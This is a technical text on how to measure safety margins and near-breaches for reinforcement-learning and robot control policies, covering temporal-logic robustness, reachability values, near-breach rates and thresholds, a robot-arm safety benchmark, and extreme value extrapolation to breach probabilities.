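The smallest wall margin is 0.08 m and the largest goal margin is 0.15 m, so $\rho=0.08$ m. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) describes robustness as roughly how far the signal can move before the verdict changes. Here every distance could be wrong by up to 8 cm and the robot would still have kept the rule.

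This minimum depends only on step 2, so it would be the same if the robot had stayed 0.38 m from the wall throughout. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) proposes averages as an alternative. An average uses more of the trace, but steps far from the wall can offset a very close approach, so the minimum suits a hard constraint better.

Robustness in metres also does not show how late the robot can start and still satisfy the rule. If it sets off one step later, its distances from the goal are 2.00, 2.00, 1.40, 0.80 and 0.30 m, and it never comes within 0.20 m. Without the delay, every distance had 8 cm to spare, yet starting one step late breaks the rule. Rules with deadlines need both robustness in metres and time robustness, a separate measure that *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) uses for such shifts.

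### Whether a breach is still avoidable

Two robots drive straight at a wall, and each can brake at 2 m/s². Both are 40 cm from the limit, but one moves at 0.5 m/s and needs 6 cm to stop, while the other moves at 1.5 m/s and needs 56 cm. The fast robot satisfies the constraint now, but even if it brakes fully, it will cross the limit in 0.35 seconds at 0.8 m/s. The table adds a slow robot much nearer to the limit.

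| Robot | Speed | Distance to limit | Time to collision | Distance left after full braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.5 m/s | 40 cm | 0.80 s | 34 cm |
| Fast | 1.5 m/s | 40 cm | 0.27 s | −16 cm |
| Slow, near the limit | 0.5 m/s | 10 cm | 0.20 s | 4 cm |

The slow robot at 10 cm can stop before it collides and the fast one at 40 cm can't, but physical distance ranks the slow robot as being in more danger. Time to collision gives the same wrong ranking. Subtracting $v/(2a)$, the braking distance divided by the speed, from the time to collision corrects this, and gives margins of 0.08 seconds for the slow robot and $-0.11$ seconds for the fast one.

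The last column is a simple case of a reachability value, which is the best that any policy could still achieve from the present state:

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ m(s_t),\qquad s_0=s .$$

The minimum is the closest approach to the constraint, and the maximum is taken over policies, so $V(s)$ is the closest approach under the policy that stays farthest away. If $V(s)$ is negative, no policy can avoid a breach from $s$. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) surveys methods that use such values. It uses the opposite sign, so the best policy minimises the worst violation.

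Direction can matter as much as speed. The car in El-Hajj and colleagues' simulation cannot brake. It drives at 1 m/s and turns at up to 1 radian per second, so its tightest circle has a radius of 1 m. If it is heading for the centre of the disc, it must start to turn at least $\sqrt{1.5^2-1}-0.5\approx0.62$ m before the edge. It is safe even one centimetre from the edge if it is facing away from the disc.

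If the model is exact, nothing random happens, and the reachability value $V$ looks only as far as the end of the episode, then the lowest $V$ in a finished episode equals the lowest margin $m$. $V$ can't exceed the present margin, because the minimum over time includes the present. It also can't be lower than the smallest margin the robot has from then on, because the maximum includes the robot's own behaviour. $V$ gives an earlier warning than $m$, but its lowest value doesn't distinguish a robot that brakes at the last moment from one that creeps along the wall at the same distance.

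The two robots do differ once the calculation allows for disturbances. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the robust form, which assumes the best control and the worst disturbance. Policy B's closest approach to the wall is typically 8 cm. The robot might reach that distance by driving parallel to the wall, or by heading for it at 1.5 m/s and braking at the full 2 m/s². If the brakes might deliver only 1.6 m/s², the robot heading for the wall could need 70 cm to stop but has only 64 cm when it starts to brake, so its robust margin is about $-6$ cm. The robot driving parallel to the wall still has a margin of 8 cm. Reachability therefore suits systems with momentum, if the evaluator can state how they move and what may disturb them.

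### The error in a learned value

Few systems are as simple as a robot that brakes in a straight line. In general the value satisfies a recursion,

$$V(s)=\min\big\{m(s),\ \max_a V(s')\big\} ,$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. Engineers can solve it on a grid of states, but Ganai and colleagues report practical use only for systems with at most six dimensions. With 100 grid points in each, six dimensions already make a trillion points. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate $V$, in one case for a system with 112 dimensions.

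Repeated updates with the plain recursion are not certain to settle on one answer. A common training version mixes in the present margin, with a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,m(s)+\gamma\min\big\{m(s),\ \max_a V(s')\big\} .$$

Mixing the present margin with the future value can give the wrong sign. Suppose the present margin is 0.40 m and every action leads to a state with a value of $-0.05$ m. With $\gamma=0.8$, the discounted value is $0.08-0.04=0.04$ m, which is positive although a breach is certain. With $\gamma=0.95$, it is about $-0.03$ m, which has the correct sign. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) notes that the discounted equation approaches the exact one as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

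El-Hajj and colleagues avoid the wrong sign by multiplying each future margin by a factor that shrinks with time. This preserves the margin's sign, and the value in the example becomes $0.8\times(-0.05)=-0.04$ m. However, over an unlimited horizon the factor shrinks every positive margin towards zero, so every state from which the robot can stay safe has a value of zero. The value still separates safe states from doomed ones but no longer measures how safe the safe states are. In tests on a two-dimensional and a three-dimensional system, the learned values closely matched a grid solution. El-Hajj and colleagues leave open whether training with a neural network always converges.

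The network adds its own errors. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) expect the largest errors in states with little training data, which makes a fixed threshold on the learned value unreliable. In their method, a robot switches from its task policy to a backup policy when the learned value falls below a threshold that adjusts to the errors of past predictions. In simulation, this adaptive threshold led to fewer violations than a fixed one. The method also guarantees a limit on how often the value at the next step falls below a predicted bound, but both numbers come from the same network, so a network that is consistently wrong could still meet the guarantee.

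Huriot and colleagues point out that a robot may recover from a state with a negative learned value. An evaluator with a simulator can look for such mistakes by starting the backup policy in many states and recording the smallest margin in each run. If the learned value is $-5$ cm and the backup policy never breaches the constraint, the learned value is too low. If the learned value is $+5$ cm and the backup policy breaches the constraint, the value is too high for that policy, although another policy might have avoided the breach.

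### How many random actions a policy can tolerate

Where no formula for distance exists, an evaluator can instead count how many mistakes the policy can tolerate. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) replace a policy's next $n$ actions with random ones, hand control back to the policy, and measure the fall in expected reward. Their safety margin is the largest $n$ such that the fall stays within a chosen tolerance for $n$ and every smaller number of random actions. The method needs the policy and a simulator that can replay the same moment many times.

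These simulations are too slow to use during operation, so Grushin and colleagues use a quick proxy, the gap between the network's highest and lowest action scores. They run 1,000 episodes to relate the proxy to the measured falls in reward, and build a lookup table meant to hold about 95 per cent of the time. For one agent that plays the Atari game Beamrider, 47 per cent of losses occurred when the safety margin was in its lowest 5 per cent. An earlier paper, *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reports that at a tolerance of one unit of reward, the same kind of agent had an average margin of 9.2 random actions overall and 2.5 one step before it lost its ship.

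Reward can fall without a breach, so an evaluator can measure compliance by the probability of a breach instead. Suppose a robot is three cells from a forbidden cell. Each random action moves it one cell nearer or one cell further away with equal probability, and the policy then retreats safely. The probability of a breach is zero with two random actions, 1/8 with three or four, and 7/32 with five. The margin is the largest number of random actions that keeps this probability within a chosen tolerance, which is two actions at 5 per cent and four at 15 per cent.

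Three actions in the wrong direction always cause a breach, so a margin of four does not protect against a stuck sensor, because a constant error accumulates while random mistakes partly cancel. The count also depends on how often the policy acts. Ten actions last one second at ten actions per second, but only a tenth of a second at a hundred.

### Several constraints at once

A policy usually has several constraints, and the smallest margin is positive only if the policy satisfies all of them. The size of that margin means little if the constraints use different units. In one of Kapoor and colleagues' tests, a cart balancing a pole must stay within 0.1 of the centre of its track and keep the pole within 12° of vertical. The smallest margin can never exceed 0.1, the cart's margin at dead centre. If the cart is 0.02 from the centre and the pole leans by 11°, the margins are 0.08 and 1, so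 the cart appears closer to its limit. In radians, the pole's margin is 0.017, so the pole appears closer.

To compare the margins, the evaluator can divide each one by a scale $\sigma_i$ in the same unit and take the smallest ratio:

$$M(s)=\min_i\ \frac{m_i(s)}{\sigma_i} .$$

One possible scale is the stopping distance or, for a motor's temperature, how much further it rises after the power goes off. Another possible scale is the typical measurement error. The table uses invented figures for a robot approaching a wall and a person.

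| Constraint | Margin | Stopping distance or further rise | Typical measurement error | Margin in stopping distances | Margin in measurement errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.30 m | 0.20 m | 0.01 m | 1.5 | 30 |
| Motor temperature | 6 °C | 3 °C | 0.5 °C | 2 | 12 |
| Person | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 0.09 m | 2.25 | 5 |

When margins are measured in stopping distances, the wall is closest to the robot and the person is furthest away. The order reverses when they are measured in multiples of the measurement error. Both rankings are correct, because the first shows whether the robot can still react in time and the second shows whether the constraint holds now. An evaluator should choose the scale before the trials and also report each margin in its own unit.

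A scale such as stopping distance can change with conditions. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *VLM-CASE* that snow can cut the friction between tyre and asphalt by half or more. At half the friction, the stopping distance doubles to 0.40 m and the wall is 0.75 stopping distances away, so the robot can no longer stop in time. The ratio of margin to stopping distance is also undefined when the robot stands still, because its stopping distance is then zero. Subtracting the stopping distance from the margin avoids this problem.

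The smallest value doesn't reflect how many constraints are close. Luo and colleagues combine the risks $R_j$ from the surrounding vehicles as $1-\prod_j(1-R_j)$, so two vehicles with a risk of 0.1 each give 0.19. This combined risk rises with the number of vehicles, and they compare trajectories only when the surrounding vehicles are the same.

The evaluator should combine the constraints' margins before calculating a single reachability value, because separate values can all be positive even when no action satisfies every constraint. For example, a car may be able to avoid the vehicle in front by braking and the lorry behind by accelerating, but have no single action that avoids both.

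### Constraints without a distance

Some constraints have no natural measure of how close a policy came to breaking them. For example, a policy either sends a forbidden command or does not. An evaluator could score the two cases as $+1$ and $-1$, but these scores give no more information than a count of breaches.

Sometimes only part of a rule can be measured as a distance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, 2022), a robot must turn a particular way if its projected path comes within 0.4 m of an obstacle in the next second. The direction of the turn is either right or wrong, but the projected distance to the obstacle shows how close the robot came to having to turn. Similarly, if a robot may not open its gripper above a person, the evaluator can measure how far away the person was when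 the gripper opened.

If the command is always forbidden, the policy's probabilities can indicate how close it is to sending it. A policy that samples its actions from these probabilities, and gives the command a probability of 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, will send it at least once in about 63 per cent of episodes ($1-0.999^{1000}$). With the same probabilities, a policy that always takes its most likely action would never send it. For such a policy, the gap between the scores of the chosen action and the forbidden one could serve as a weak measure of distance, because a network's scores may not match the real danger. In the game Pong, for example, Grushin and colleagues found that the network seemed to underrate some important moments.

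An evaluator can also estimate how likely a breach is from each state, or how soon it will come. Ganai and colleagues describe a value based on a cost of 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the value is the probability of ever reaching a breach, which also suits systems with random outcomes. With a discount factor $\gamma$ and a deterministic policy and environment, it equals $\gamma^k$ when the breach is $k$ steps away. For example, a value of 0.59 with $\gamma=0.9$ means the breach is five steps away. A value learned by a network needs the same checks in simulation as any other learned margin.

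## Near-breach rates and what they predict

The simplest way to use per-step margins is to count near-breaches, events in which the margin stays positive but falls below a threshold fixed in advance. With a threshold of 0.10 m, policies A and B no longer tie. The threshold is one standard deviation above B's average closest approach of 0.08 m, so about 84 per cent of B's episodes contain a near-breach. It is 3.75 standard deviations below A's average of 0.40 m, so under 0.01 per cent of A's episodes contain one, and an evaluator would most likely record none in 1,000 episodes.

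### Episodes, steps and opportunities

An evaluator can divide near-breaches by episodes, by steps or by opportunities. An opportunity is an occasion on which the policy could have come too close, such as one drive past the wall. Let episode $i$ have $T_i$ steps, $K_i$ near-breaches and $O_i$ opportunities, let $m_{i,t}$ be the margin at step $t$, and let $h$ be the threshold. The three rates are

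$$R_{\text{episode}}=\frac{\#\{i:K_i\ge 1\}}{N},\qquad R_{\text{step}}=\frac{\#\{(i,t):0<m_{i,t}<h\}}{\sum_i T_i},\qquad R_{\text{opportunity}}=\frac{\sum_i K_i}{\sum_i O_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes and $\#$ means "the number of".

They can rank two policies differently. In the invented example below, a patrol robot passes a wall ten times per episode and a courier robot passes it once. Each runs for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps.

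| | Patrol robot | Courier robot |
|---|---|---|
| Passages along the wall | 1,000 | 100 |
| Near-breaches | 100 | 40 |
| Episodes with a near-breach | 65 | 40 |
| Steps below the threshold | 500 | 800 |
| Rate per episode | 65% | 40% |
| Rate per step | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Rate per opportunity | 10% | 40% |

The patrol robot has more episodes with a near-breach, but its near-breach rate per passage is only a quarter as high. The rate per episode is useful to someone who shares a corridor with the robot for a whole shift. To choose between the two control policies, the rate per opportunity is better, because the number of passages depends on the job rather than the policy's skill. The rate per step also depends on how long each near-breach lasts.

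What the evaluator counts as an opportunity for a near-breach can change the rate a great deal. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a hierarchy that road-safety researchers use. Interactions are ordinary encounters between road users. Conflicts are interactions that would approach a collision under some model of how the vehicles move, and near misses are conflicts severe enough to deserve a safety review. If a car has 1,000 interactions, 50 conflicts and 5 near misses, its near-miss rate is 0.5 per cent of interactions or 10 per cent of conflicts. A policy gets credit for avoiding conflicts only if the rate is calculated per interaction.

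### The threshold is a choice

The constraint does not determine whether the cutoff for a near breach should be 10 cm or 11 cm. Driving researchers face the same difficulty with time to collision. Ferrag and colleagues classify an event as a near miss below 1.0 second and as unsafe below 0.5 seconds, and describe these values as consistent with established traffic-safety standards. Salah and colleagues give 1.5 seconds as a common threshold. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same figure, and also reports limits between 0.6 and 2.0 seconds in the literature for headway, the time gap to the vehicle in front. A time to collision of 1.2 seconds is therefore a near miss under the 1.5-second threshold but not under the 1.0-second one.

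Near-breach rates also depend on how time to collision is calculated. Salah and colleagues cite a finding that time to collision along a single line can differ by roughly 20 per cent from a calculation that uses the vehicles' full outlines and headings, even when the value is below 1.5 seconds. A difference of that size is enough to move many events across a threshold.

For policies A and B, the share of episodes whose smallest margin falls below the threshold changes as follows.

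| Threshold | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m (breach) | 0.00003% | 0.003% |
| 0.02 m | 0.0001% | 0.13% |
| 0.05 m | 0.0006% | 6.7% |
| 0.10 m | 0.009% | 84% |
| 0.20 m | 0.6% | over 99.9% |
| 0.40 m | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 0.60 m | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

At a threshold of 0.60 m, the two policies have similar near-breach rates. At 0.02 m, an evaluator running 1,000 episodes would expect only one or two near-breaches from policy B, and about one in four such evaluations would have none. The gap between the policies is clear at thresholds between these two, but an evaluator could make it almost any size by choosing the threshold after seeing the data.

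The remedy is to report the near-breach rate as a curve over all thresholds. When the rate is counted per episode, the curve gives the share of episodes whose smallest margin is below $h$, for every $h$ from zero upwards. Its value at zero is the ordinary breach rate. Plotting the curve needs no extra measurements, since the evaluator only has to sort the episodes' smallest margins. A compliance test still needs one threshold chosen before the trials, but the curve lets readers see whether the verdict depends on that choice.

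Two policies' curves of near-breach rate against threshold can cross, which measuring at a single threshold would not show. Suppose one policy's closest approach to the wall is 15 cm in every episode, while another stays half a metre away in 97 episodes out of 100 and comes within 2 cm in the other three. At a threshold of 20 cm, the first policy has a near-breach rate of 100 per cent and the second 3 per cent. At 5 cm, the rates are zero and 3 per cent.

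Publishing a threshold can also lead to policies that stay just outside it. If a designer has enlarged the hazard region by 10 cm for training, a test with a 10 cm threshold may find few near-breaches. The curve would show a steep rise at 10 or 11 cm, because many episodes have their closest approach there.

### Policies that never meet the hazard

A robot that stays at its starting point, two metres from the wall, has no breaches and no near-breaches at any threshold below two metres, so even the full curve makes it look excellent. A robot that sets off and stalls halfway has the same record. Neither had any opportunities to breach, so their rates per opportunity are zero divided by zero, which an evaluator should report as no evidence rather than as a rate of zero.

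Automatic scoring rules can reward this behaviour unintentionally. Ferrag and colleagues sort simulated drives into four outcomes. A drive is unsafe if the car crashes, runs a red light or has a time to collision below 0.5 seconds. It is a "safe stop" if the car is stationary before the stop line while the light is red and does not later cross on green. As written, these rules count a drive in which the car never moves as a safe stop, if the light is red at some point and nothing hits the car.

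A reward function can have the same weakness in one of its parts. Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning*, train a policy to control a car's throttle and brakes near pedestrians. Apart from a penalty for hitting someone, the safety part of the reward is

$$-\zeta\,\frac{v^2}{d+\epsilon},$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $d$ its distance from the pedestrian, $\zeta$ a positive weight and $\epsilon$ a small constant. At 10 m/s and 20 m from the pedestrian the penalty is about $5\zeta$. At a standstill it is zero at any distance, so this part on its own would teach the car to stay parked. Asodia and colleagues add a separate reward for speed, which gives the car a reason to move. An evaluator who reports only the collision rate has no such counterweight, and a stationary car can bring that rate down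 to zero.

An evaluator can usually detect a policy that does nothing from its return or success rate, but partial avoidance is harder to detect this way. Suppose a cautious policy reaches the wall in 20 episodes out of 100 and has a near-breach in 10 of them, while a capable one reaches it every time and has a near-breach in 20. The near-breach rates across all episodes are 10 and 20 per cent, so the cautious policy looks safer. Among episodes where the policy reaches the wall, they are 50 and 20 per cent. An evaluator therefore needs to report exposure, meaning how often the policy met the hazard, and coverage, meaning how much of the hazardous part of the task it ever attempted.

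### Violations per opportunity in simulated kitchens

Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, applied these ideas to robot arms. Their benchmark counts actual violations, not near-breaches, but it has the same problem with denominators and deals with it more thoroughly than most. It monitors ten kinds of rule in eight categories:

| Category | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Collision and contact | No unsafe contact |
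| Grasp stability | A steady grip until release |
| Release stability | A released object comes to rest |
| Cross-contamination | No contact with clean items after raw food, until sanitised |
| Action onset | Safe conditions before each action starts |
| Mechanisms | The arm backs off after a door or drawer hits something, and returns it to a safe state |
| Containment | Transferred food or liquid ends up in its container |
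| Enclosures and access | Nothing goes into an occupied microwave, the arm reaches only into fully open spaces, and it lets go only when the object is inside |

The rules are temporal logic formulas that evaluate to true or false, and software checks them at every step. A formula that has failed once would normally stay failed for the rest of the episode, so Huang and colleagues pair each one with a recovery condition. The check restarts when the robot meets this condition, which means one episode can contain several violations of the same rule.

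Most rules apply only after something has happened. The rule about a steady grip, for example, applies only once a grasp begins. Each such occasion is a triggered event. If a rule has $N_\varphi$ triggered events and $V_\varphi$ violations, the main measure is $V_\varphi/N_\varphi$, the number of violations per triggered event. The benchmark also divides the time spent in violation by $N_\varphi$. Coverage is the share of the rules triggered in human demonstrations of a task that the robot also triggered in an episode.

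The test used seven general-purpose robot policies. Five of them ($\pi_0$, $\pi_{0.5}$, GR00T N1.5, GR00T N1.6 and RLDX-1) ran on 50 kitchen tasks from the simulator suite RoboCasa365. These five, plus Cosmos Policy and OpenVLA, ran on 40 simpler tabletop tasks from another suite, LIBERO. Each policy attempted each of its tasks 50 times, for a total of 2,500 kitchen episodes for each of the five and 2,000 tabletop episodes for each of the seven.

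Depending on the policy, 29 to 42 per cent of episodes on the kitchen tasks contained at least one violation, compared with 3 to 27 per cent on the tabletop tasks. Failed episodes had between 1.7 and about 7 times as many violations per triggered event as successful ones, but successful episodes still had 0.007 to 0.041 violations per triggered event. On tasks that involved plating and serving food, successful episodes had more violations, with about 0.10 per triggered event compared with 0.06 overall.

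Tabletop policies that succeeded more often also had fewer violations per triggered event, with a correlation of −0.99. On the kitchen tasks the correlation was +0.66, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the most capable policies are often the least safe per opportunity. With only five policies, the kitchen correlation is not statistically significant. Five pairs of unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, more than 20% of the time. The kitchen results don't suggest that more capable policies are safer, and they are only weak evidence that more capable policies are less safe.

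A comparison of three training methods for GR00T N1.5 best shows why violations should be measured per triggered event. From the weakest method to the strongest, success rose from 17.8 to 54.7 per cent and violations fell by 26 per cent. Triggered events also fell by 26 per cent, and violations per triggered event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055 across the three methods. The violation count alone would suggest that the better policy had become safer, when it had only fumbled less and so had fewer chances to break a rule.

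Grasp stability violations fell from 0.044 to 0.025 per triggered event, while containment violations rose from 0.038 to 0.082. The average hid these changes because contacts and action onsets, whose rates barely moved, made up 88 per cent of all triggered events.

Violations per triggered event rose from about 0.03 in the shortest kitchen tasks to 0.075 in the longest, a factor of 2.5. The share of episodes with a violation rose more steeply, fivefold from 12 to 60 per cent, because longer tasks also offer more occasions for a violation.

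Coverage worked as intended. In tasks of similar complexity, failed episodes had more triggered events than successful ones but involved fewer distinct rules, because a failing robot repeatedly grasps and bumps the same things without making progress on the task. Across policies, coverage rose with success while the number of triggered events fell.

That pattern is also a weakness of the main measure. A clumsy policy with 40 triggered events and two violations has a rate of 0.05, while a neat one with 10 triggered events and one violation has a rate of 0.10, despite having half as many violations. For collisions, the triggered event can itself be an unintended contact, so a policy gets no credit in this ratio for avoiding an object altogether. In practice, the policies ranked the same whether violations were counted per episode or per triggered event. The ratio is also not a probability,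 since it can exceed 1. It did so for cross-contamination (1.15 to 1.96), because one contaminated gripper can break the rule several times.

An exploratory test with instructions to be careful shows how a robot can lower its violation rate by doing less. A short safety instruction reduced GR00T's success rate from 43.9 to 26.4 per cent and the share of episodes with a violation from 71.8 to 69.4 per cent. A long list of safety rules reduced success to 6.9 per cent but violations only to 65.1 per cent. These figures do not match the main results for the same training method, in which 35.5 per cent of episodes had a violation, so only the direction of change is informative.

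Huang and colleagues also tested how far their verdicts depended on seven numerical thresholds. Changing six of them made no difference within the ranges they tried. The seventh sets how long a forbidden contact must last before the monitor records a violation. Raising it from the default of one second to two seconds reduced agreement with a human reviewer from 100 to 75 per cent.

### Extrapolating from near-breaches to breaches

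We can use near-breaches to compare policies, and also to estimate how often a breach would occur even if none has. The estimate uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists apply to floods. This works because, for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which observations pass a sufficiently extreme threshold approximately follow a distribution from one family, the generalised Pareto, whatever the rest of the original distribution looks like.

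The procedure has three steps. The evaluator chooses a threshold $u$ and keeps only the episodes whose smallest margin falls below it. For each of these, the evaluator takes the depth $y=u-m$, where $m$ is the smallest margin, and fits a curve of the form

$$\Pr(\text{depth}>y\mid m<u)=\Big(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi} .$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets how quickly the tail falls off and the shape $\xi$ sets how it bends. A breach means that the margin has reached zero, which is a depth of $u$. If $p_u$ is the share of episodes below the threshold, the estimated breach probability is then

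$$\Pr(\text{breach})\approx p_u\Big(1+\frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi} .$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 episodes fall below 0.05 m and the fitted scale is 0.01 m. Then $p_u=0.05$ and $u/\sigma=5$, and the predicted breach rate depends on the shape parameter.

| Shape $\xi$ | Share of the 50 episodes' tail that reaches zero | Breach probability per episode |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | $e^{-5}=0.67\%$ | 0.034%, or 1 in 3,000 |
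| 0.2 | $2^{-5}=3.1\%$ | 0.16%, or 1 in 640 |

With a shape of zero, each further centimetre reduces the chance by the same factor. A positive shape makes the tail heavier, and a negative one ends it at a depth of $\sigma/|\xi|$, here $0.01/0.2=0.05$ m. This is exactly the limit, so the fitted curve assigns zero probability to a breach.

Fifty episodes are too few to distinguish these cases. In large samples the standard error of the estimated shape is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of episodes below the threshold. With a shape near zero and $n=50$ this is 0.14, so a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.28 either way and includes all three rows of the table. An evaluator who reported 0.034 per cent without the interval would be leaving out most of what the method shows, and one who reported zero would be claiming, from 50 close calls, that a breach is physically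 impossible.

More data do not remove every error, because the Pareto curve is exact only in the limit of an extreme threshold. Policy B's true breach probability is 0.0032 per cent. An evaluator who knew the exact distribution of the policy's margins below 0.05 m and fitted a Pareto curve with the same mean and variance would get a shape of −0.14, a scale of 0.010 m and an estimate of 0.0011 per cent, about a third of the true value. With the shape fixed at zero, the estimate would be 0.022 per cent, about seven times the true value.

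A lower $u$ would reduce this bias but leave fewer episodes to fit. Cavadas and colleagues describe the same trade-off and look for a range of thresholds where the estimated shape stays stable. The fitted values should also be close to independent, which is easier to achieve with the smallest margin from each episode than with a value from every step.

An alternative is to divide the data into blocks and fit a related distribution, the generalised extreme value distribution, to the most extreme value in each. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, prefer this method for vehicle trajectories because it doesn't require choosing a tail threshold or separating overlapping events. Its drawback is that a block with no close approach still contributes a value, which provides little information about the tail.

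### How the estimates compare with collisions

To check an extrapolation, researchers need a setting with enough collisions to count. Cavadas and colleagues used a driving simulator, in which 100 people overtook slower vehicles on a two-lane road. The drivers completed 1,287 overtaking manoeuvres and had another 9 head-on and 2 rear-end collisions. Cavadas and colleagues estimated the probability of a collision by fitting only the completed manoeuvres, with one block per manoeuvre.

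| | Head-on | Rear-end |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of closeness | Time to collision with oncoming car | Time gap to overtaken car |
| Manoeuvres below the cut-off | 463 (below 1.5 s) | 492 (below 2.0 s) |
| Collisions | 9 | 2 |
| Observed probability, given a close manoeuvre | 1.9% | 0.40% |
| Estimate from near misses | 1.95–1.97% | 0.33–0.34% |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. With nine collisions, the 95 per cent interval for the observed head-on probability runs from 0.7 to 3.1 per cent, so an estimate of half or one and a half times the observed value would also have fallen within it. The rear-end comparison rests on only two collisions, so it tests almost nothing. Cavadas and colleagues also compared several cut-offs against the observed collision rate and considered predictive performance when choosing among them, so the choice was not independent of the result. Their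 narrow intervals (1.92 to 1.98 per cent in one case) are about as wide as the sampling error from a million simulated draws, and appear to leave out the much larger uncertainty in the fitted curve.

The fit with a Pareto tail did worse. Its estimates were far from the observed probability for head-on collisions, but came close for rear-end collisions after the data were rescaled. The quality of the prediction therefore depended on which version of the theory the analyst chose, even though the people, road and manoeuvres were the same. An analyst with no recorded collisions could not have known which prediction to believe.

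Evidence from real roads is harder to get. *PRISMA* (de Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier studies successfully predicted crash frequency with extreme value methods. One such study, from 2006, estimated the frequency of right-angle crashes at urban intersections from the time gaps between vehicles that crossed paths. But crash records are incomplete, as Cavadas and colleagues point out, so a mismatch between predicted and recorded crashes may be due to the records.

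Anis, Zhou and Lord applied the block method to recorded traffic at 28 sites along a boulevard in Miami and obtained predictive accuracy scores of 0.75 to 0.89. The score is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. It measures only how well the model ranks cases, so it would be the same if every risk estimate were ten times too high. The risk they estimate is the chance that time to collision falls below a critical threshold, which is not strictly a crash.

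Given this record, extrapolation can provide a rough estimate of a robot policy's breach probability, with a wide interval, but it doesn't justify putting a figure as precise as 0.034 per cent in a safety case.

### When breaches have another cause

The main objection to extrapolating from near-breaches is that breaches may come from a different mechanism. Extrapolation assumes that a breach is a near-breach that went slightly further. Suppose policies A and B share a software fault that freezes the range sensor in one episode out of 2,000, after which the robot drives into the forbidden zone. The fault adds 0.05 percentage points to both breach probabilities, raising them to about 0.050 per cent for A and 0.053 per cent for B. Extrapolating from the margins in ordinary episodes would still make B seem about a hundred times as dangerous as A. The fault would not occur in about six out of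 ten runs of 1,000 episodes, and the near-breaches would give no sign of it.

A high near-breach rate can also overstate the danger, because a policy may run close to a limit while controlling its distance well. For example, a robot that docks precisely might have a closest distance to the wall that averages 5 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. At a threshold of 10 cm it has a near-breach in every episode, yet its average is ten standard deviations from zero margin. A less precise robot that averages 30 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, has a near-breach in only about 2 per cent of episodes but breaches the limit in about one episode in 740.

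Extreme value theory handles the case of the docking robot well, because the fitted tail reflects how much the margins vary as well as how many fall below a line. It does not handle the case of the frozen sensor. De Gelder and colleagues make the related criticism that the estimate depends entirely on the fitted distribution, so it takes no account of a change in the driver's behaviour. The estimate therefore needs new data if the policy is retrained or the room becomes more crowded.

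One partial answer is to analyse each cause separately. Cavadas and colleagues modelled head-on and rear-end collisions separately, and let the distribution of near misses vary with conditions such as the speed of the vehicle in front and the curvature of the road. An evaluator of robots can similarly sort near-breaches by cause, for instance into tight turns, late braking and people stepping into the robot's path. Engineers need to deliberately test any way they know of breaching the constraint that never appears among the near-breaches.

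The evaluator can also test part of the extrapolation with a second run. For policy B, the evaluator could fit the tail to one run of 1,000 episodes, predict how many episodes in the second run will have margins below 3 cm, and compare that with the actual number, which should be about six. A large discrepancy would show that the closest approaches do not follow the same pattern as the rest. Agreement would make the curve more credible down to the smallest recorded margin, but not below it.

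A different answer replaces the fitted curve with simulation. de Gelder and colleagues estimate the probability of an event $C$, such as a crash, from the present situation $x$ as

$$\Pr(C\mid x)=\int \Pr(C\mid x,y)\,p(y\mid x)\,dy ,$$

where $y$ describes what the surrounding traffic might do next and $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability density of each future, which they estimate from recorded data. They simulate many futures and count how often the event happens. If a person near the robot will walk on with probability 0.9, which leads to a breach 1 per cent of the time, and will turn towards it with probability 0.1, which leads to a breach 20 per cent of the time, the total is $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.20=2.9$ per cent.

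This uses a model of the driver or control system being evaluated, so the result changes when the policy does. An evaluator could start such simulations from recorded near-breaches to find out which ones came close to a breach. The simulator must still model whatever causes breaches. If nobody has modelled a frozen sensor, for example, the simulations will miss the breaches it causes. De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that there is no known ground truth for risk that could be used to compare two such measures. They instead check whether theirs moves in the expected direction, for example whether it gives a higher estimate for a situation known to be dangerous than for a safe one.

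## Time spent at the boundary and the length of breaches

An approach to the limit counts as one near-breach whether it lasts a tenth of a second or a minute. The same log of margins shows how long the policy stayed close each time and, if it crossed the limit, how long it took to get back.

### Four numbers from a logged margin

Let $m_t$ be the margin at step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps, $h$ the near-breach threshold and $\Delta t$ the time between steps. The boundary band is the set of states with a margin between zero and $h$. The evaluator then proceeds as follows:

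1. Set $b_t=1$ if $0<m_t<h$, and $b_t=0$ otherwise.
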